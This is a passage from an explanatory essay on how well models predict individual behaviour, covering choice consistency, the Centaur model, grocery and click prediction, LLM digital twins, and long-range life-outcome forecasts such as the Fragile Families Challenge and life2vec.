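A very flexible model can be nearly complete without describing people in particular, because it could fit almost any pattern of answers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, which measures how badly a model fits made-up data, and suggests that there is a trade-off between the two. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) averages a theory's performance over the settings it allows, whereas the usual measure uses only the settings that best fit the data. A theory that fits well with a few settings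 and badly with most therefore scores lower than it would on the usual measure. The average is closer to the situation of a forecaster who has no data yet for choosing the settings.

### The same gamble twice

Since the late 1980s, economists have tested people's consistency by offering them the same pair of gambles twice in an experiment. Commonly, between a quarter and a third of people switch their choice. This limits how accurate any predictor can be, even one with perfect information about the person.

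Suppose 25% of people switch gambles when they face the same choice twice. If everyone is equally inconsistent and the two answers are independent, each person makes their usual choice about 85% of the time, because 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is about 0.25. The predictability ceiling is then about 85%. But 25% would also switch if half the people always chose the same gamble and the other half tossed a coin. The best method would then be right about everyone in the first group and half of the second, so the ceiling would be 75%. The true ceiling lies between these two figures. If a third of people switch, the range is 67% to 79%.

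These ranges may be too high, since a person who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Asking more often would give a better estimate for each person. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses data from the same tournament in which 686 people each made about 517 choices over 20 to 28 gambles, or roughly 20 choices per gamble. But these people also saw the results of their choices, so someone who switched may have been learning.

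The limit on how accurately a choice can be predicted varies between gambles. Nearly everyone will take $20 over $10 every time, while a choice between two gambles that a person likes equally is close to random. A researcher can therefore make people look more predictable, or less, by choosing which questions to ask.

### Centaur and the next choice

Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, predicts a particular participant's next response. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 160 experiments written out as text, with the instructions followed by what each participant saw and chose on every trial. It covers 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on,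 with 0.15% as many parameters, to predict the participants' responses.

The researchers held out 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of existing psychological models 0.56. These scores mean the models gave the actual choice a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

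Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, where lower scores are better. In one, people chose between magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training version, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a psychological model. In another, people chose repeatedly among three sources of reward, and Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98 for a psychological model that the researchers had fitted to a similar task with two options. Guessing at random among three options scores 1.10, so almost nothing from that fit carried over to the new task, and Centaur's lead there is partly due to the weak comparison.

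The main comparison also put the psychological models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants, because they wanted to predict the choices of people whose data weren't used in fitting. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices in the session, so its predictions can adjust to that person's habits.

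Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They found that Centaur beat the psychological models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models once the choice history was removed.

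Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks where Centaur did best. They removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four tasks, although a model that followed the new instruction would have predicted J every time. When they left only the choices, Centaur still predicted better than those models on two of the four. Its predictions were most accurate with the original text, so it was using the task description to some extent.

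If the only goal is to forecast the next button press, it is legitimate to use earlier presses, which are as good as any other record of past behaviour. Relying on them becomes a problem when no such record exists, for example on a person's first choice, or when the situation changes and the old pattern stops.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model can score well on predicting the next choice and still fail to reproduce a person's behaviour. If a participant chooses machine A 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses B 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. Its only error is the switch, which is the choice the experiment was about. If the rule generated the choices itself, starting with A, it would choose A forever.

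When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices in such a task, it adapted weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched at all. They compared it with behaviour from a standard learning model, not from real people, which weakens this test. They also used real data from a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left, and Centaur failed to reproduce that pattern. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation on that task and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Both results can be right, because Binz and colleagues looked at total earnings and estimated strategies, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed as the end approached.

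Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Bowers and colleagues write in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it lacks basic human limits, and Science (2025) reported that it could recall far too many digits for a human and respond at superhuman speed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe it as a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's output means sharing their mechanisms. A forecaster can accept these criticisms and still use Centaur's forecasts, but they are a reason to expect failures in tasks where human limits, such as a short memory, decide what people do.

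Some later evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), software agents built psychological theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can carry over. But the test compared how often people chose each option, so it supports using Centaur to predict groups more than individuals. Psych-101 also contains little about age, personality or income, and Binz and colleagues say they still want to add individual differences.

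### Groceries: the old items and the new ones

Supermarket loyalty schemes keep long records of each customer's purchases. Researchers use these records for *next-basket recommendation*, in which a model predicts the contents of a shopper's next basket from earlier ones. Li, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, re-tested published methods under the same conditions because it was unclear how much the field had improved. They scored repeat items, which the shopper had bought before, separately from new items, which count as exploration.

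*Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) explains that repeat items are much easier to predict because a shopper's earlier purchases usually number in the low hundreds, while a grocery catalogue can hold more than 50,000 products.

Suppose a woman has bought 200 different products from a shop that sells 50,000, and her next basket will contain six of them and four she has never bought. A random guess from her old products is right 3% of the time, and a random guess from the rest of the catalogue about 0.008% of the time. A model with ten guesses should therefore use nearly all of them on old products. If four of its guesses are right, all of them old products, it will have found 40% of the basket, but that figure doesn't show that it found two thirds of the repeat items and none of the new ones.

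The overall score also rewards models for ignoring new products. A model that replaced good guesses of milk and bread with two new products would probably score worse, even if it were much better than its rivals at finding new products the shopper might like. One method may therefore beat another only because it guesses more products the shopper has bought before. A sensible baseline is to predict the products each shopper buys most often, much like guessing that phone users are at their most frequent place.

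As with places, whether a product counts as new depends on which purchases the data includes. *Are We Really Achieving Better Beyond-Accuracy Performance in Next Basket Recommendation?* (2024) points out that each basket added to a shopper's history may leave fewer items to explore. A shop with two years of data will tend to find its customers more predictable than one with two months, even if they shop the same way. A shop will also count a product as new if the customer has been buying it for years from a competitor.

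Predicting repeat purchases is enough for planning stock or reminding people what they have run out of. A shop that wants to introduce customers to products they don't yet buy has to predict which ones they will buy, from a list hundreds of times longer and without any history of the customer buying those items.

### Clicks

Online advertising meets the conditions for good prediction almost perfectly. The only outcomes are click and no click. A large website can record millions of cases a day, and most clicks come within seconds or minutes. But almost nobody clicks, so few individual forecasts are interesting.

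Suppose a company can show an advertisement a million times, and 2,000 of those showings (0.2%) would lead to a click. Each showing costs a fifth of a cent, and each click is worth 50 cents. If the company buys 100,000 showings at random, it pays $200 for about 200 clicks worth $100, so it loses about $100.

Suppose a model ranks the million showings by how likely a click is, and the top 100,000 have a click rate of 1%, five times the average. Buying those costs the same $200 but brings 1,000 clicks worth $500, for a profit of $300. The model turns a loss into a profit even though it can't identify who will click. In the top group, 99 out of 100 people don't click, so the most accurate forecast for each of them is still "no click".

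Accuracy is as unhelpful here as it was for the milk shoppers. Predicting that nobody clicks is right 99.8% of the time, while predicting a click for everyone in the top group would be right only 90% of the time. The second prediction would have a precision of 0.01, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.02. Even if the company used the two groups' exact click rates, 1% and about 0.11%, as probabilities, the R² would be below 0.004.

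The probabilities can still be very good, and the company can test them the same way as the doctor's 70%. If the true rate in the top group is 1%, 100,000 showings should produce close to 1,000 clicks. A company that got only 700 would know within a day that its forecast was wrong and could correct it before buying more showings.

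## Models built to answer as a particular person

Models that predict people's choices of gambles, groceries and clicks learn from many similar past cases. Sometimes there are none, for example when a company wants to know what a particular customer would think of a product that doesn't exist yet. One proposed solution is a *digital twin*, a language model that is given a real person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person. Unlike Centaur, which needed extra training on millions of choices, a typical twin needs no extra training. The personal information goes in the prompt before each question, so one model can imitate any number of people.

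### How researchers build a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins from long interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script other researchers had written, which begins by asking for the person's life story, and added follow-up questions based on the answers. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

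To question a twin, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, an instruction to imitate the person, and up to four survey questions at a time. They left out 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, because the model could have copied those answers from the transcript.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. Its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions over three sessions, on topics including personality, reasoning ability, and attitudes to money and risk. In a fourth session they answered 88 of the questions again. These came from classic experiments on judgment and a study of whether people would buy certain products at certain prices. The researchers hid the answers to those 88 questions from the model and gave it the rest, about 128,000 characters per person.

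In the first analysis by Park and colleagues, the interview twins reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that twins given only demographic details reached about 70% on the same measure. The Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the participants' own test–retest consistency of 81.7%.

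Twin-2K-500 gives partial credit for answers on a scale, while answers to yes/no questions are either right or wrong. The score for a scale answer is 1 minus the size of the miss divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

### Nineteen new studies

Famous surveys and experiments may be in a language model's training data, which could make digital twins look more accurate than they are. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The topics included hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The team preregistered 164 outcomes and the main measures, then asked each person and their twin the same questions.

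They also tested the model with less information about each person, and compared everything with random answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's personality, reasoning and preferences did not make the twins detectably more accurate than a few demographic facts did. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 is not statistically significant. The twins were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model with no information about the person.

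Random answers score 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for close answers, so a score of 0.75 is only about 0.12 above random. If someone's real answer is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a random answer will be 1.7 points away on average, which is an accuracy of 0.71. If the real answer is 7, the average miss is 3 points and the accuracy is 0.5.

The correlation is a better test of whether twins can tell people apart, because Peng and colleagues calculated it separately for each outcome, across the people who answered. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for at most 4% of the variation between people. If the answers roughly follow bell curves, and you pick two people at random, their twins will put them in the right order about 56% of the time. A coin would manage 50%. (The model with no personal information scores slightly above zero because some participants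 saw different versions of a question.)

### Why both results can be right

A twin can get many answers right by giving the answers that most people give. Park and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and this time they reported how well simple rules do. Choosing the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time on the General Social Survey. People repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, so a rule that ignores the person reaches 75% of people's own consistency. The 85% in the first analysis should be compared with a baseline of about 75% rather than zero.

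Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each Twin-2K-500 participant's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers to it. This average reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0% when scored the same way. It also beat the language model in the three other datasets they examined, by between one and three percentage points. Of the 52 papers they reviewed that applied language-model predictions of this kind, only six had compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six had included this baseline.

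The comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, because calculating the average requires surveying real people on the same question, while a twin can answer a new question without a survey. But a twin that predicts a person's answers less accurately than the average does is a poor guide to what makes that person different.

The average answer reveals little about individuals. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and each has a twin, a model built to answer as that person. If someone mixes up the files so that Ana gets Dev's twin and Dev gets Ana's, the average of the twins' answers stays the same.

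| Person | Real answer | Twin | Twins after the mix-up | The average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Eva | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| *Average* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Accuracy* | | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Correlation* | | 0.95 | 0 | none |

The mix-up leaves the average and spread of the twins' answers unchanged, so a researcher who only wanted to know what people think on average would never notice it. But the correlation with the real answers falls from 0.95 to 0. The accuracy is still 0.80, the same as predicting 4 for everyone.

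Ahn and colleagues applied the same method to the twins from the 19 studies, subtracting each question's average from the real answers and the twins' answers so that only differences between people remained. The squared correlation between the two sets of answers was 4.4%. When they reassigned the twins to other participants 10,000 times, the squared correlation never rose above 0.04%. The twins therefore contain some information about the particular person, but not much.

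The way a correlation is calculated matters just as much. Suppose a survey asks whether stealing is wrong and whether queuing is fun. Nearly everyone gives a high answer to the first question and a low one to the second, so any sensible set of answers will correlate highly with Maria's across questions, even if it has nothing to do with her. A correlation across people for one question leaves out this shared pattern and measures only how well the twins capture differences between people.

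Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations Park and colleagues reported were across questions, within each person. The supplement to the newer analysis gives correlations both within each person and across people for the original model, GPT-4o. For the five personality traits, the correlation was about 0.76 within each person (in a sample of 100) and 0.48 across people. For the economic games, it was about 0.42 within each person and only 0.09 across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap with newer models on Twin-2K-500, where correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and those within a person were much higher.

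Correlation ignores constant errors, so it can also rise when accuracy doesn't. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If their digital twins answer 3 and 5, each is off by 1 point, just as they would be if both answered 3, but 3 and 5 put the two people in the right order. This is how the full record could raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20 without making the answers more accurate.

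### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether twins could replace some participants in an experiment. They used 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which each person saw one of two versions of a question. To replace a participant, a twin has to predict whether that person would answer above or below the average of those who saw the same version.

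In one experiment, participants chose between options described either as gains or as losses. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, a fairly good match. Among people who saw the same version, however, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. Even in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, an unlimited number of twins would reduce the number of participants a researcher needs by less than 7%. The twins' average effect in that experiment was also in the opposite direction from the real one, so matching individuals and matching the group do not always go together.

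The averages are not always right either. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error you would get by asking only eight to ten people. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins reproduced which effects were large and which were small, but typically made them about five times too big. Some errors occur because the model knows something most people don't. In a classic test of whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses, Zhang and Ma found that one model gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95% of cases. The irrelevant number affects people because most of them have to guess.

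In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users, about 870 words per user on average, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. The average errors seemed fairly low, but they were often just as low when the models received no posts. On openness to experience, two of the small models had an average error of 0.47 points on a five-point scale without the posts, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4 with them.

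The errors behind that average varied widely between users. GPT-4 missed by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everybody as fairly open will be nearly right about most of them and badly wrong about the rest. Giving the models more text didn't reliably help. The sample is small and the models are old, so we can't infer much about current systems from the exact errors, but it would be useful to test any twin on people at the extremes in the same way. Peng and colleagues found a related problem with the full record, where the twins' answers varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

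### Noise or missing information

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the twins perform poorly because people are inconsistent, which would keep any method from doing much better. They used the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, about four weeks apart. Suppose the average rating of a film is 4 and Maria rates it 6, a difference of +2. If she rates it 6 again a month later, the difference is stable, and if she rates it 4, it was noise.

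Stable differences made up 61% of the variation around the averages, and noise the other 39%. A perfect predictor would therefore have a squared correlation of about 61%, while the twins reached 5.3%. Most of the variation the twins miss comes from lasting features of the person.

The researchers then divided the stable part in two. Some people tend to give higher answers than others, whatever the question, and this accounts for 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 depend on the combination of person and question, like Maria's unusual fondness for one film. The twins recovered about a third of the first part but only a tenth of the second, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the second.

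This suggests that general descriptions of people are the wrong kind of information for many questions. But the records contain more than the twins use. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other participants' answers to each question, reached a squared correlation of 15% in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times the twins' score. That training gave the regression an advantage, because it could fit how other people's records relate to the specific question. Part of the twins' shortfall is therefore learning error. The gap between 15% and 61% may come from information missing from the records, or from patterns too complicated for a regression.

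### Richer records

Defenders of digital twins can argue that better information about each person would solve the problem, and newer results from Park and colleagues partly support them. On the General Social Survey, twins given only demographic details were right 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer. Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and interviews combined with other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. This last figure is two thirds of the way from the 59.3% baseline to the rate at which people match their own earlier answers.

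The researchers also checked whether the twins were copies of a generic respondent. The demographic twins gave the same answer as a model with no personal information 75% of the time, and the same answer as the real person only 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic model 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time, so they captured information about individuals, and much more than Peng and colleagues found. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, the company that claims 85–99% accuracy, and a fourth owns part of it, although they collected the data before the company existed.

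The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 100 people, the twins had each person's other survey answers, and accuracy fell from 64% to 60% when the whole block of related questions was removed.

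Zhang and Ma similarly found that a selection of the most relevant earlier answers predicted personality answers almost as well as the full record. Ahn and colleagues report that the digital twins in Twin-2K-500 captured a fair amount about people's support for policies and almost nothing on the other questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns which survey answers matter for each question, and in which direction, because adding more context is not enough.

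Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games, which are a harder test because participants played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from the most data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins still chose the highest-earning option more often than people did. Two hours of conversation about someone's life and opinions can help predict that person's other opinions, but so far it hasn't helped predict their choices when real money is at stake.

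### Newer models

Peng and colleagues tested their twins with some later language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None did better than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.23. Zhang and Ma ran six newer open or Chinese models on Twin-2K-500, and their accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original 71.7%.

Results on other tasks are a little better. Park and colleagues gave the same interviews from 50 people to a series of OpenAI models, and accuracy on the General Social Survey rose by five percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, to 70%. The participants themselves scored 80%. Wang and colleagues tested twins on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, a topic that should suit them because a person's party is obviously relevant. GPT-5.4 did best of the six models, with an average correlation of 0.22, compared with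 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini.

Chatbots may not become better imitators as they improve, because companies train them to be helpful and correct, and ordinary people are often neither. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called Psych-201, this later stage of training made models less like people across several model families, and that describing a person to a chatbot didn't improve predictions of that person's behaviour.

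### Training on behaviour

Another proposal is that models should learn from what people do. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best score in their study. A much simpler method that used decision trees and no language model reached 72.6%. Both methods need a large group of people who have already answered the question.

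Training helps much less when the question is new. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. On those experiments, its squared correlation with people's differences from the average was 7.6%. On 40 experiments it hadn't seen, the figure was 0.7%, below the 1.8% for an ordinary model without this training. A second version, trained differently, only matched the ordinary model on the unseen experiments. Training the Twin-2K-500 twins raised the variety of their answers in the 19 studies from 63% of the human level to 93%, so as a group they looked more like real people, but it cut the question-specific information about each person by more than half. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the starting model, and it did worse than GPT.

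A person's own past answers to the same kind of question are more useful. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The models received seven of a smoker's ratings and predicted the other three. They predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45–49% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than language models without the smoker's own ratings. The researchers didn't compare the models with a rule that repeats each smoker's most common rating, so some of the gain may come from learning how generously each smoker rates.

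*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes models that learn from a person's screenshots, keystrokes and clicks to predict what that person will do next on the computer. Like a shopper's loyalty card history, this record can contain thousands of similar past cases, so it may well make digital twins more accurate at predicting more of the same behaviour. But twins were originally attractive because they could answer questions nobody had asked the person, and those questions have no past answers to learn from.

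## Life events years ahead

Most of the forecasts so far were about the next hour, the next shopping basket or the answer to another survey question. Schools, courts and welfare agencies often ask about events further off, such as whether a child will fail at school or a family will lose its home. Past habits help little in predicting these events, because they happen only once or a few times in a person's life and a lot can change between the last record and the outcome.

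### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of such forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study of about 5,000 children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The age-15 answers were not yet public, so the organisers could use them as a test (Princeton University, *Projecting the Outcomes of People's Lives with AI Isn't So Simple*, 2020). They gave outside researchers about 13,000 variables per family from birth to age 9, plus the age-15 outcomes for some of the families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest.

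The teams had to predict six outcomes. Two were the child's grade average and "grit", or perseverance. The other four were whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered (such as hunger or unpaid bills), whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

Salganik and Edin report that 160 teams built models, and that the best R² on held-out families was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and 0.06 or less for eviction, job loss, job training and grit. For those last four outcomes, the best forecast by any team was hardly better than predicting the average for everyone. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019) describes the entry that won on the three outcomes in its title by combining three kinds of machine-learning model. It reports that the entry's predictions were at most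 20% better than predicting the average.

The organisers also compared the winners with a regression that used only four variables, chosen by an expert sociologist. The 160 teams had 13,000 variables to work with, but their best models did only modestly better. Garip (2020), commenting on the results, found it striking that all the methods did poorly.

Claudia Roberts, a computer science student at Princeton who took part, first trained 200 models. Then, at the organisers' suggestion, she read through the survey questions by hand and cut the 13,000 variables to 1,000. The team that did best on material hardship used an automatic method to select 339 variables. The team noticed that mothers' answers were especially useful and that past outcomes predicted future ones well. The same regularity makes "same as last time" a good baseline for predicting shopping and travel.

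Sara McLanahan, who ran the underlying study, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out more. The six outcomes may also have been unusually hard to predict, and the teams may have had too little data, with only about 2,100 families to learn from and 13,000 variables for each. Later studies have tested these last two explanations.

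### Nearly five hundred outcomes

Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes instead of six, using the same families and the same six-year time horizon. They started from all 1,616 variables in the main data file for age 15, added some scales that combine several answers, and removed variables that would be hard to interpret, such as questions only some families had to answer. The remaining outcomes ranged from household income to how many school days a week the teenager ate breakfast.

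No expert could design a separate model for each of 484 outcomes, so the researchers automated the work. They combined two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of choosing up to 50 variables, and 17 types of model, including neural networks, which gave 340 combinations. They also tried dozens of settings for most types of model, bringing the total to as many as 15,160 models per outcome.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Automation probably doesn't explain the low scores, because on the five outcomes that both studies predicted, the automatic procedure scored about as well as the winning teams in the Challenge.

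Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others. The table shows several of the most predictable ones and, for comparison, the score of a simple regression on the one earlier variable most closely related to each outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the best procedure | R² of the one-variable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
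| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Number of the caregiver's other biological children at home | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Most of these things change slowly, and the study had usually measured them, or something similar, earlier. A child who is heavy at nine tends to be heavy at fifteen, and a couple who are married when the child is nine are often still married six years later.

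The one-variable rule does nearly as well as the best of thousands of models on most rows. Across all 484 outcomes, the median skill over this rule was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. The rule beat the chosen model for 31% of outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best of so many models with so few families.

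The apparent exception is height, whose skill of 0.29 disappears once the baseline also includes the child's height percentile at age 9, as the earlier example showed. For height as the teenagers reported it, the two-variable baseline scores 0.58 and the best procedure scores 0.61.

The same might happen with other outcomes where the models seem to have some skill. For example, it would help to know both the number and ages of the children living at home now to predict how many will live there later, but the rule can use only one of these. Nobody has built a good baseline for each of the 484 outcomes. Since a better baseline can only reduce the skill, the median of 0.01 if anything overstates how well the complicated models do.

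Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes concerning only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those concerning only the teenager. If you pick one outcome of each kind at random, the parent's will be more predictable 72% of the time. One reason could be that the study had asked parents the same questions in earlier years, while some questions for teenagers, such as those about dating, were new. But parents were also more predictable when the researchers compared only outcomes that the study had measured before, and when they compared only new ones. Another possible reason is that adults lead more settled lives than teenagers.

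Scales were more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. This makes sense because chance events partly cancel out in an average. Whether a girl gets an A in maths may depend on one teacher or one bad exam, while her average grade across subjects depends more on things that last. These patterns are weak, though, and both groups contain some outcomes that are easy to predict and many that are nearly impossible to predict.

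These results are a limited guide to practice because they concern events years ahead, while welfare agencies often want forecasts for the next few weeks or months. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to be higher over shorter periods, since there is less time for something important to happen, but their study doesn't show how much higher.

### Lives as sequences of events

A defender of prediction could still object that surveys every few years record a life poorly. Denmark's national registers are much better, recording to the day what people earn, what job they do, where they live and what hospitals diagnose them with. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used these registers and argued that with such detailed data "a different picture of individual-level predictability emerges" than in the Challenge.

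The life2vec model uses the transformer design behind modern language models. The researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language. One might describe a month's pay as a manager in a bank in the town of Køge, and another a hospital visit with a diagnosis of bronchitis. A person's records, placed in order, form something like a text. The main data set covered the years 2008 to 2015 for about 3.3 million residents aged 25 to 70.

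The model learned many of the relationships within these records. It received each of the 100 income levels as an arbitrary label, with no information about which were higher, but after training it had arranged all 100 in the right order. It also placed related diagnoses and related jobs near one another.

The researchers then used the model to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the four years from 1 January 2016, using only records from before that date. They scored the forecasts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between yes/no forecasts and what happened, and corrected it for people whose fate was unknown, for instance because they had emigrated. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines, which included insurers' life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks.

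A correlation of 0.41 is useful for finding groups at high risk, but it is far below 1. An ordinary correlation of that size would account for about 17% of the variation, roughly as much as the best forecasts of grades in the Challenge, though the two tasks are too different to compare closely. The researchers also looked at five people who had died even though the model had placed them among those at lowest risk. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

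Life2vec estimated the probability that a person would survive a fixed four-year period, not when they would die. The Technical University of Denmark overstated this in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), which said that such models could "even estimate the time of death". Savcisens and colleagues called life2vec a research prototype that nobody should use for real-world tasks in its current state. Tina Eliassi-Rad, one of the researchers, said in the Santa Fe Institute's *Predicting human lives via sequences of life events* that people shouldn't use tools like this to make predictions about real people, though the tools could help show how policies are affecting them.

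This kind of data is also well suited to predicting early death, because serious illness often comes first and appears in hospital records. Work records helped too, and accuracy kept improving as the researchers added more types of data. But success in predicting death is little evidence that evictions or grades can be predicted. Life2vec was significantly better than an older type of neural network at predicting people's answers to only four of ten questions about how extroverted they are.

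A more recent model, *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It started as a language model with 24 billion parameters, which already contained general knowledge about schools, jobs and illnesses, and was trained further on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. Given someone's history up to a random point, LifeSentence predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best baseline, a set of decision trees. When the models also had to predict the person's age at the event, LifeSentence was right 35.3% of the time and the decision trees 15.0%.

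The language model was only a little better at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. The 61.6% figure also needs careful interpretation because some events are almost certain to come next. People who start military service nearly always finish it, and predicting that raises a model's score. The test also assumes that there will be a next event, whereas a real forecaster has to allow for nothing happening. Accuracy was lowest between the ages of 20 and 30, when many people leave education, change jobs and marry. When the researchers gave the model a future event and had it predict when it would happen, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

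### Who will have a child

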